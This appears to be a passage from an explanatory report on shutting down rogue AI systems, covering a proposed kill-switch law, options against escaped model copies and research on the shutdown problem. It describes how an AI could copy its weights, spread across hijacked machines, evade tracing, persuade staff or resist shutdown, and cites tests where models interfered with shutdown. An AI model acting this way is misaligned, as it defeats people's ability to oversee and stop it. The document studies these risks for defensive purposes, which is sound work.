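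Foreign customers have even less say. In *The Anthropic episode*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argues against reading the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe. He is probably right, since Americans lost access too. But a European hospital that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it, with no right to be heard in Washington.

People who fear misuse therefore have some reason to prefer the AI Kill Switch Act to the present situation. It would limit orders to defined incidents, require a proportionate response, make the Secretary report to Congress, and let companies challenge orders in court. But it would also add a new power without restricting the vaguer one that the government used in June. The Secretary would have to consult two other senior officials, but no independent expert would have to examine the evidence, and an order could last indefinitely.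 A time limit like the one in Britain's emergency law would address much of the objection. The Secretary could still stop a system at once on thin evidence, but would then have a week or two to convince a judge that it should stay off.

Lieu wants the bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. On 26 November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. If it does not pass both chambers in time, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because House Democrats will hold the majority in January and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

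## Could anything stop copies spread around the world?

Probably nothing could quickly stop all the copies unless people knew which machines they were running on. A government can order companies to switch off machines, but each company can switch off only those it controls. The most detailed study of the more drastic options is RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025). It examined a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and AI programs that hunt other AI programs, and found that none was likely to work reliably. Armies bombed data centres in two wars in 2026 and put some sites out of action for months, but most customers with copies of their data elsewhere could carry on.

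### What a copy needs to run

To run outside its home data centre, a model needs a copy of its weights, electricity and enough memory to hold the weights. It also needs a harness to act as an agent. The machines it runs on must belong to someone who rents them out, lends them or doesn't notice an intruder.

Memory is the main obstacle. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and fits on one or two servers with AI chips, but it can also run on a large server without them. The model uses only about 32 billion parameters to produce each piece of text, and these take up 32 gigabytes at one byte each. A server that reads 500 gigabytes a second from its ordinary memory could therefore produce at most about 15 pieces a second, which is slow for a business with many customers but fast enough for one agent.

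Home computers are much less suitable. If each has 24 gigabytes of fast memory, at least 42 of them would have to share one copy, and every piece of text would pass through all 42 in turn. At 30 milliseconds per step over home internet connections, a piece would take about 1.3 seconds and a page of 700 pieces about 15 minutes. The group could work on many pages at once, but it would stall whenever an owner turned off a computer, until another replaced it. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, would fit on a single home computer but would be much less capable.

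In laboratory tests, AI agents have copied a model's weights to another machine and started the copy there, though the security they faced was usually weaker than a leading developer would have.

If a developer has released a model's weights openly, nobody needs to steal them. Anyone can download Kimi K3, for example, and run it on about two servers with eight large AI chips each. The developer has no list of who has done this and cannot stop their copies.

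Open release also makes a dangerous copy harder to recognise. When a developer keeps its weights secret, any copy outside its own machines and those of its partners is evidence of theft. But thousands of people may have lawful copies of an open model, and a dangerous copy might differ from a university's only in the software around it and the notes it keeps. Open release does let defenders study the same weights and practise detecting the model's behaviour, but they still have to find where the dangerous copy is running.

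Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess ways to prevent copies from spreading in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about loss of control. They judge that governments could restrict the release of high-risk models without new technology. Models could also be built to run only on particular hardware, so that stolen weights would be useless elsewhere, but the paper rates this among the measures that lack even working prototypes.

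### Finding the machines

An appendix to the same paper discusses emergency shutdown. The first task is to find the hardware that a rogue AI system is running on. Internet messages carry a numerical IP address, which points to an internet provider or cloud company. That company's records may identify the customer and the machine, and staff can then turn the machine off.

This works best when the system has spread to only a few data centres. If it sends its messages through other people's computers, investigators have to trace each link, perhaps through countries that won't help. The address may also lead only to the harness, while the model runs somewhere else. Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks, hidden patterns in a model's choice of words, could help to identify its output. But a watermark shows which model wrote a text, not where the model ran, and anyone who controls the software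 that picks the words can leave it out. Barnett and colleagues warn that finding copies on home computers or a network of hijacked machines could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

Police have cleaned up large networks of hijacked computers before. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers that controlled one such criminal network, Emotet. In April they used those servers to remove its software from victims' computers, but Emotet was back by November. Emotet depended on central servers that police could seize, whereas an AI agent whose copies each had their own model and instructions would not need any.

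An incomplete search might delay the spread only briefly. If investigators shut down 99% of 1,000 copies in one night and the remaining ten doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 again within a week. That growth rate is invented, and copies of a large model could not multiply for long without finding many more suitable servers. The supply of servers is therefore a good place to intervene.

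Barnett and colleagues propose several ways to restrict the spread of AI copies. Cloud companies, payment services and online job platforms could verify that their customers are real, identified people, making it harder for an AI system to rent machines or earn the money to pay for them. Security specialists could look for weaknesses before an emergency so that there are fewer machines to break into. Publicity campaigns could ask people not to cooperate with a rogue system. These measures would slow the spread but would not shut down copies that were already running, and identity checks would not prevent a person from choosing to host one.

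The paper says it is unclear whether a shutdown would be technically feasible if the copies had spread widely outside data centres. It lists cutting parts of the electricity grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and widespread cyberattacks as subjects for further research.

### A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere

Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He left out cutting the power to particular data centres because its effect would be local, and missile strikes because they would be hard to carry out worldwide. He assumed an extreme emergency, in which the AI system threatens humanity or the survival of the US government and can keep itself running without human maintainers.

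The first option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, or HEMP. Gamma rays from a nuclear explosion in space knock electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off an intense pulse of radio energy. The fast part of this pulse can damage electronics directly. A slower part drives currents through power lines, much as a solar storm does, and could black out the grid.

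At its strongest, the fast pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre at the ground, 2.5 million times the field of 20 volts per kilometre in a severe solar storm. Across a conductor one centimetre long, that is

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

which can permanently damage small components. Longer wires pick up more.

Buildings weaken the pulse. Windowless metal siding cuts the field tenfold (20 decibels), so the same centimetre of conductor would pick up 50 volts. That is still far more than a chip runs on, but the server's metal case, surge protectors and built-in protection against static electricity would reduce what reached the chip. Vermeer notes that the construction of large computing sites may shield them especially well. He concludes that nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

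The United States set off a nuclear weapon at high altitude in July 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime. It put out a few hundred street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, and its radiation later disabled several satellites. Electronics have changed so much since then that the test is a poor guide to what would happen to a modern data centre.

Coverage is another difficulty. A single pulse can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000, an area slightly smaller than Iceland. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land. Covering a tenth of it at that strength would therefore take

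15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

and the contiguous United States alone would need 50 to 100. The explosions would also have to be spaced out, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that the next depends on.

Covering a tenth of the land would be enough only if people knew all the copies were there. If they knew that, they might also know which data centres to disconnect, and Vermeer thinks less destructive options would probably be better then. A pulse might also miss copies of the weights on unplugged drives, which have no long wires attached.

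Nuclear-armed countries could not easily distinguish such an attack from the start of a war. They would see warheads launched and their infrastructure failing, and might retaliate. Even if they didn't, the survivors would have to fight the AI system without much of their electricity, computing and communications. If the system had shielded machines or could restore itself from backups, the attack would have hurt people more than it hurt the AI. Vermeer finds it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold.

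### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer concludes that even shutting down the whole internet, which the law professor Thinh Nguyen considered the only sure kill switch, would probably not be enough. Vermeer analyzes three ways of doing it.

| Method | What it would take | What a copy might still use |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the largest networks from telling others how to reach them | Simultaneous control of nearly all of them, many outside the United States | Routes through smaller and private networks |
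| Shut down the servers at the root of the domain name system | Control of 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States | Numerical addresses and saved records |
| Disconnect cables and exchange points | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world | Satellites, private links and connections within a country |

The domain name system translates memorable names into IP addresses. Vermeer thinks it might be the easier target, because nine of the root operators are American and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But many networks save recent answers, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and software can use IP addresses directly. He calls the system "a solution to a human problem". Removing it might therefore hamper people more than the AI system.

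Physically disconnecting the internet would be more thorough but much harder. Internet companies exchange traffic at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there were more than 600 active or planned submarine cables in early 2025. A few exchange points carry a very large share of traffic, so losing them would cause severe disruption. However, large companies have private links that bypass them. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale.

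Ukraine provides similar evidence on a smaller scale. Russian strikes on data centres in September 2026 interrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in Kyiv. In The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026), Anatolii Frolenkov, who represents an internet exchange point, said Russia would have to strike a hundred sites continuously to take the country offline.

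A government can do far more inside its own borders. Egypt's government ordered internet providers to disconnect in January 2011, and most of the country stayed offline for about five days. Many governments doing this together could achieve much more than the United States could alone, so Vermeer's assumption that one country acts by itself may make the task look harder than it is. His objections about satellites and private links would remain, though, and the governments would have to agree while the system was still spreading.

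Even a partial shutdown that left only slow connections would interfere with copying. At one megabit per second, sending a terabyte of weights takes about three months. A page of text takes a fortieth of a second, so copies already running could still exchange plans. Cutting the fast links would therefore limit a large model's spread more than it would limit cooperation among its copies.

Cutting internet connections would also stop any agent whose harness and model were on opposite sides of the cut. A copy with both on the same server would keep running. People would then have to find and remove these copies without the internet, while payments, hospitals and emergency services also struggled without it. The shutdown might contain the AI system but would not remove it, and reconnecting too early would let the copies spread again.

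### Hunting an AI system with AI

Vermeer's third option is to release other programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the AI. The other, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

Both would need to break into computers, withstand an opponent that adapts, and stop when people told them to. These requirements conflict. If designers restrict a hunter so that it stays under human control, it may lose to a system without such restrictions. If they remove the restrictions, they may lose control of the hunter too. An off switch built into the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue system could find it and use it first.

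The hunter would have an advantage in computing power. Governments and companies could give it whole data centres, while a rogue system might have to use machines it had broken into. Vermeer therefore considers AI tools more promising than the other two options, but calls them highly speculative.

A program called Welchia offers a modest but discouraging precedent. In August 2003, it spread across the internet, deleting a harmful program called Blaster and installing Microsoft's repair for the weakness Blaster used. Welchia generated so much traffic while looking for more computers that it disrupted networks. A program that hunted AI copies would operate on a larger scale, on computers whose owners had not agreed to it, and it could not reach weights stored on a disconnected drive.

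Vermeer suggests using AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit any further spread, and HEMP only if everything else fails. The order matters because cutting the internet would also cut off hunters that spread through it. He thinks even the combination might fail, so he puts more weight on preventing the emergency and agreeing in advance what each country would do. RAND has begun to rehearse such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

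### Bombing data centres

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from building a system that could dominate or endanger the rest. Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres.

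The threat is aimed mainly at projects still under way. These are much easier targets than escaped copies, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in very large buildings that satellites can see.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that the scheme would be less stable than nuclear deterrence. Governments can usually tell when a nuclear attack has happened, but they may not know how far a rival's AI project has advanced, agree on what progress would justify an attack, or be confident that sabotage would stop it. The last doubt is serious because a rival with checkpoints elsewhere could resume training wherever it had enough chips. Supporters can reply that advanced chips are scarce, so losing a large site might still delay the project for a long time.

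*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, and does not propose restricting the pace of AI progress. Greater resilience would make American AI harder for an enemy to sabotage. Like backup generators, it could also make the AI harder for Americans to stop in an emergency.

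When *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, there was little evidence of what bombing would do to a large cloud company. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026) calls this the first time a country had deliberately attacked commercial data centres in wartime. AWS designs each region to survive the loss of one availability zone, but the drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

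The damage lasted far longer than any of the power cuts described earlier. Fires, power failures and water from the fire-suppression systems added to the harm from the explosions. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. In Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), the sites were still offline in mid-September. (Iran claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but by Markovic's account that region had already been out of service for months.)

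Mint's *Decoded* (2026) reports that some customers permanently lost data, but that AWS said most had resumed work in other regions from backups or copied data. According to Fortune (2026), the US military used AWS to run Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence work, and Iran said it had attacked the Bahrain site because of AWS's military customers. Destroying three buildings in the Gulf could not have stopped Claude, which already runs in several data centres, as Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) points out.

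Ukraine's attacks on Russia that October did more damage to AI services. América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios* lists strikes on three data centres of the technology company Yandex on 8, 9 and 11 October. The first centre hit held two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Drones then hit sites of the bank Sberbank and the social network VKontakte. Yandex's voice assistant and several AI chatbots suffered lasting disruption, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), and most experts expected repairs to take months or years.

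Russia was unusually exposed. Its laws require companies to store data inside the country, and a former head of Yandex Ukraine estimated that about 80% of the country's data centres are in or near Moscow. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres but lost three in four days. Sanctions make the chips hard to replace. Bombing can therefore cripple an AI service if it depends on a few known buildings that are all within reach and its owner cannot easily move it or buy more chips.

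Smaller programs moved more easily. The internet company Cloudflare found that traffic from Russian networks of bots, the automated accounts used to spread disinformation, had shifted to other hosts after the strikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Some early reports had claimed that the strikes shut these networks down. A harness is also a small program, so an AI agent could move in the same way if it still had a model to call.

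A government could rarely justify bombing a data centre to stop a rogue copy. If the host country agreed to help, officials could disconnect the building and keep the weights and logs for investigators. If it refused, bombing the building would be an attack on that country. Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă* reports that Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, told Politico that a data centre counts as a military target only if it contributes effectively to military operations and destroying it brings a concrete military advantage. A civilian site unknowingly hosting a copy might not meet that test.

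Owners are also learning to spread out their data and computing power. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries, and Russian companies may now look for computing power abroad. The Emirates are considering dividing a planned five-gigawatt AI campus into a network of data centres across the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). No single strike could destroy the whole project, but in an emergency, anyone trying to shut down an AI system running there would have to reach many more buildings.

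## Would a capable AI system allow itself to be switched off?

Today's AI systems usually stop when people tell them to, and an operator who controls the machine can end the program even if the model would have carried on. A more capable system might try to avoid shutdown, because staying on helps with almost any goal. Researchers have proposed ways to build systems that would not do this, but these either rest on assumptions that may fail in an emergency or make the system less useful. A system with no reason to avoid shutdown would also have much less reason to spread copies of itself outside its operators' control.

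### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In a longer explanation, quoted in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026), he says that a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch improves its chances. The same is true of a machine that has to cure cancer or calculate the digits of pi.

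An AI system could try to avoid being switched off without being conscious or fearing death. It only has to compare plans by how likely they are to succeed, much as a route planner avoids a closed road. When researchers say that a system "prefers" an option, they mean that the option ranks highest in such a comparison. Very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying on and acquiring money, which philosophers call instrumental convergence.

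Alexander Turner and his colleagues formalized the idea mathematically in 2021. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one of their examples, in which an agent's first move is to enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Only the rooms offer further choices. A simplified calculation shows why those choices matter. Suppose an agent can end up in any of *n* lasting situations, including being off, and its goal gives each a random value. Being off is then the best outcome for one goal in *n*, which is a third of goals if there are three situations and 1% if there are 100.

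But developers don't pick goals at random, so Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to account for training. They assumed that training settles what an agent does in familiar situations and leaves every goal consistent with that behaviour equally likely. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds this implausible because AI models, like people, learn general concepts such as theft. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes does not need a separate lesson about albino snakes. He is right about the assumption, but he accepts that models still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, and a shutdown request during a real emergency would be an unfamiliar situation.

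The argument also depends on the system pursuing a single goal, which current systems need not do. A language model's training shapes its behaviour too, and as Conitzer notes, a goal in the prompt is only one influence on its output. A system might have several goals, including respect for what people want, and Thorstad points out that these could outweigh the benefit of staying on. He adds that a catastrophe for humanity would defeat many goals, so a system with any of those goals would have a reason to stop before causing it.

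This reply shows that resistance is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about future agents that developers train to finish long tasks despite obstacles. Such an agent could learn to treat a shutdown as one more obstacle. It might leave the switch alone and start a copy of itself on another machine, which would serve the goal just as well if that machine can fetch the coffee.

### The off-switch game

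Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system would have a reason to leave its switch working. In their model, a robot considering an action can bypass the person in charge and act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. The person can then press the switch or let the robot go ahead. The robot aims to benefit the person but is not sure what the person wants.

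Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who always judges correctly, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = +6, which makes it the best choice. The robot gains by leaving the switch alone because the person's decision contains information that the robot lacks.

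Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

This is above zero as long as *e* is below about 0.43. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does best to switch itself off, so in this example bad human judgement never leads it to disable the switch. It can when the robot is more confident that the action is good. The table keeps the same payoffs and varies only the probability that the action is good.

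| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which it still defers | What it does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Bypasses the person |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Bypasses the person |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Bypasses the person |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right leaves its off switch working only if the person makes fewer than about one mistake in 50. A robot that is certain, whether or not its certainty is justified, gains nothing by deferring to the person and does worse if the person makes any mistakes.

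Sometimes a system should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. An advanced AI system might come to see its operators as similarly unfit to decide when to switch it off. It could be right about their abilities in general but wrong about the decision at hand.

One lesson is to build systems that stay unsure of what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this by proving that a system without uncertainty will disable its switch when the person is imperfectly rational. But a system that is too unsure is not much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the system has more actions to choose from. The uncertainty may also shrink as the system learns. If it can find out what people want by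 some other means, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

Giving either the person or the AI system more information can make the system less likely to defer to the person about being switched off. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows this in a model where each knows things the other does not.

The result also depends on the robot trying to benefit the person. If a system with some other goal saw a person try to switch it off, it would learn only that somebody objects, which gives it no reason to stop. The game is therefore most useful as a warning about systems that serve people's interests but are overconfident. It does not show how to make a system serve those interests.

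### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and three colleagues had approached the problem differently in 2015. They wanted what they called a corrigible system, one that accepts correction whatever its goal is. As Thorstad sets out, such a system would have to

- tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off
- not manipulate or deceive them
- tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, that break
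- preserve the programmers' control as the system itself changes.

Soares and his colleagues looked for a way to add this behaviour to an existing goal. Suppose the system scores 10 for finishing its work and 1 for shutting down after someone presses the button. It then has a reason to stop people pressing the button. If its programmers raise the score for shutting down to 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed. They can adjust the scores so that the two are always equal, but according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this achieves is a robot that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such a system would have no reason to break the button or to repair it, so it would not meet the third requirement. It might also disable the button by accident while doing something else, even if it could easily have avoided this.

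Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed that the difficulty arises under more than one way of scoring. He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In the situation he considers, the agent can leave the button alone or make a press more or less likely.

For example, suppose the button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent interferes, and 100% if the agent presses it itself. If the agent values staying on at 10 and being off at 6, leaving the button alone is worth 8 on average, interfering is worth 9.6 and pressing it is worth 6, so the agent interferes. If the two values are reversed, pressing the button is worth 10, so the agent presses it. Any difference between the two values gives the agent a reason to tamper.

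Thornley proves that this happens whenever an agent meets six conditions. Most are ordinary requirements of consistent choice, such as preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. The most questionable condition is that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about whether it tampered with the button to get there.

Patience makes the problem worse, according to an earlier abstract of Thornley's paper. Suppose an agent gains one unit for each day it stays on, and values each day at 90% of the day before. Its whole future is then worth 10 units. If it values each day at 99% of the day before, its future is worth 100. Lowering the chance of shutdown by ten percentage points is worth one unit to the first agent and ten to the second, so the more patient agent will give up ten times as much to tamper with the button. Developers who want agents to carry out projects lasting months are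 asking for this kind of patience.

Thorstad responds to Thornley by comparing an AI system to his dog, which wants to eat disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. Similarly, an AI system might generally prefer to stay on but prefer to stop once a person asks. People rarely send an urgent shutdown command without a reason, so a system that cares about consequences should also treat the command as evidence that its actions may be harmful. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will not always do what people want, but he suggests that, as with his dog, this does not mean they will kill people.

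This is a fair objection to the claim that the theorem alone proves AI systems will resist being switched off. But it applies only to a system that cares about human wishes or welfare. People will need a backstop mainly when training has gone wrong, and one way it could go wrong is by producing a system that lacks this concern. Judging how likely that is requires empirical evidence, which neither the theorem nor the dog example provides.

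Thornley has since worked with Carissa Cullen and others on agents that have preferences between runs of the same length, but not between longer and shorter runs. In a simple grid world, an agent of this kind chooses at random whether to postpone its shutdown, then collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. Their training method worked well in these small worlds. Thorstad objects that choosing at random can waste a lot of value. If a short run yields one coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that picks each half the time collects 50.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A company might accept the loss for an agent that could do serious harm, but it would be tempted not to if a rival's agent collected all 100 coins.

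### Making shutdown the goal

If almost every goal gives a system a reason to avoid shutdown, one possible solution is to make shutdown its goal. In 2016, Jarryd Martin and two colleagues described an agent that scores zero when it is off and below zero in every other situation, so it shuts itself down as soon as it can. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) calls such an agent fairly safe but not very useful.

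Conitzer proposes a way to get useful work from an AI system whose primary goal is to shut down. If the system could not shut down, its secondary goal would be to help people. Its developers would run it inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. They would make the outer one as strong as they could. The inner one would be deliberately weak, with a shutdown button just outside it, so that any system with dangerous abilities could easily get out and press the button. A system without those abilities could not reach the button, so it would help people instead.

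For example, developers worried about the system gaining unrestricted web access could set up a website that shut the system down when it visited. If it gained that access, its best move would be to go straight to the site. To guard against manipulation, they could add puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would shut the system down when solved and be easier than manipulating a real person. These safeguards would shut the system down once it reached a set level of capability, without anyone having to notice the danger.

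Conitzer raises many objections to his own idea. A system might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first build other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. It might put off shutting down until it had finished its other work, because it had been trained to complete every task. It might waste time looking for a way to switch itself off. People could also depend on a system for years before a new scientific discovery let it reach the button and it suddenly stopped.

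He then sets out four assumptions under which the scheme would prevent anyone from creating a dangerous AI:

1. Every dangerous ability, at a level below the point of danger, is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system at that lower level before they build a stronger one.
3. That system gets out and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger systems.

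Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. The fourth seems least likely to hold for a commercial product, because a model that switches itself off earns nothing. Its developer could get it working again by strengthening the inner sandbox, but that would defeat the purpose. The third assumes that developers can reliably give a system the goal they intend. If they could do that, they might be able to make it accept shutdown without the sandboxes.

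The scheme would also be less useful if the AI were stolen. A stolen copy might keep the goal but lose the button, so it would have to find another way to shut down, perhaps one its designers had tried to rule out. Conitzer recommends the idea only as an addition to other safeguards, and at present it seems suited to no more than that.

### From tests to deployment

In tests, most AI models comply with shutdown requests most of the time, as Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod*, but some have carried on working or interfered with the shutdown mechanism. This does not show that deployed models are trying to survive. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) point out that ambiguous instructions explain much of the resistance in some earlier tests, since a model told both to finish a task and to stop may misjudge which instruction takes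 priority. They found this kind of behaviour uncommon in more realistic tasks. A model's refusal also has little practical effect when the operator controls the machine it runs on.

Compliance in these tests is also limited evidence of how a system would behave elsewhere. The systems get their goals from instructions, and Biyani and colleagues warn that a system might resist more strongly if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. Their tests also begin when the shutdown request arrives, so they would not detect an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one.

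How AI systems behave on average is weak evidence of how they would behave in an emergency. Suppose that one system in 100 would resist shutdown, and that such systems are 20 times as likely as others to cause an emergency. They would then cause about one emergency in six. These numbers are invented, but resistance should be more common in emergencies where people need a backstop than in a random sample of tests.

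### Persuading people and preparing for storms

A system that opposed its shutdown would have more ways to defeat a kill switch than to withstand a solar storm, because a kill switch depends on people, and the system could interfere with them at every step. In the earlier example of an emergency response, the whole sequence worked in 77% of cases. That would fall to 24% if the system hid its activity and reassured the staff, so that monitors and staff each did their part 50% of the time instead of 90%. Monthly tests of the switch would not reveal the problem, because the system would not have tampered with the switch itself.

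Operators may be able to reduce a system's incentive to resist by promising to suspend it rather than delete it. Alexander and Simon argue that an advanced system may be less inclined to cooperate with people who can delete it at will, and that a cooperative system is easier to switch off than one that resists. A system that expects to resume its work after a month's suspension loses less than one that expects deletion, so it has less reason to take risks to avoid being switched off. The system would have to believe the promise, and the promise would help less if the system had a deadline or expected its developers to change its goals during the suspension.

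A deliberate power cut also depends on a human decision, but its last step is physical. Once someone opens the breaker between the batteries and the servers, nothing the model has written can keep the chips running. The system would have to act earlier, by placing copies elsewhere or interfering with the computers that control the power supply. Google's generator controllers in London blocked a command from staff because of a design mistake, and an agent with access to such controllers might block one on purpose. A breaker that staff can open by hand avoids this danger, if they can reach it. In an accidental blackout, the system would have nobody to persuade and usually no warning, so it could only have prepared for blackouts in general.

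An AI system could not stop a solar storm with arguments, bribes or threats, but it might avoid the damage by moving. The forecast would give it time to copy its weights elsewhere, and a system that planned further ahead could avoid exposed regions altogether or choose sites that generate their own power. Investigators can follow a system that moves from Virginia to Singapore, whereas the areas a storm damages do not depend on where the system has gone.

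Even a system that gladly deferred to people would have reason to prepare for a solar storm, because a storm is unrelated to whether the system should stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish a person's decision to press the switch from a random event such as lightning, which is unrelated to whether the robot's action is good or bad. In the example with payoffs of +10 and −20, the action has an expected value of −2. If lightning has an even chance of stopping the robot before it acts, the expected value is halved to −1, because lightning is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one.

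The operator also wants the service to survive the storm. An obedient system and a rogue one might therefore both send a copy of the weights to a safer region the day before, and staff watching the transfer could not tell which kind of system they had. If the company always required a person to approve such transfers, a copy sent without approval would at least be a warning sign.

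## When would a shutdown be worth its cost?

A shutdown is justified if it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Pausing one agent does so little harm that a faint suspicion is reason enough. Cutting off the internet worldwide might cost tens of billions of dollars a day, and long blackouts kill people, so these measures need much stronger evidence and may be the wrong response even to a real danger.

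### Losing AI services

The best measurement of life without an AI service dates from spring 2023, when Italy's data-protection authority ordered restrictions that made ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the daily output of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Experienced Italian programmers got less done on routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code. *Beyond Code* (2025), which reviews research on the ban, reports no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, though programmers resolved fewer bug reports and requests.

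A shutdown today would probably cause larger losses than Italy's ban on ChatGPT did. When the ban began, ChatGPT had been public for only four months and mostly answered questions, and Italians could get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN). Companies now use AI in customer service and give AI agents long tasks.

Outages also seem to be more frequent. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the internet-testing company Ookla, which counted days when Americans reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with an AI service. Across four services, there were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later. But Ookla defined the usual number as each service's median over the whole period, so a service that grew quickly would pass the threshold more often towards the end, even if it failed no more often. Claude,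 which had hardly any reports in early 2025, accounted for 39 of the 51 days.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had outages, which they fixed within two to three hours. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, SpaceX said a failure at its Memphis data centre had affected Grok and the partners that rent computing there. Anthropic rents a SpaceX data centre. Some users suspected that people who had lost Claude and Grok then overloaded ChatGPT. Nobody has confirmed this, but deliberately shutting down one popular model could overload its rivals in the same way.

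Few lives depend directly on a chatbot, but a shutdown is more dangerous where an organisation has dismissed the people, or removed the older software, that used to do the work. RAND researcher Jackson (2026) warns in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that failures will be extremely difficult to deal with in infrastructure that can't function without AI.

### Losing data centres and the internet

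A data centre also runs payments, bookings and hospital records, so closing one costs more than withdrawing a model. For a sense of scale, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

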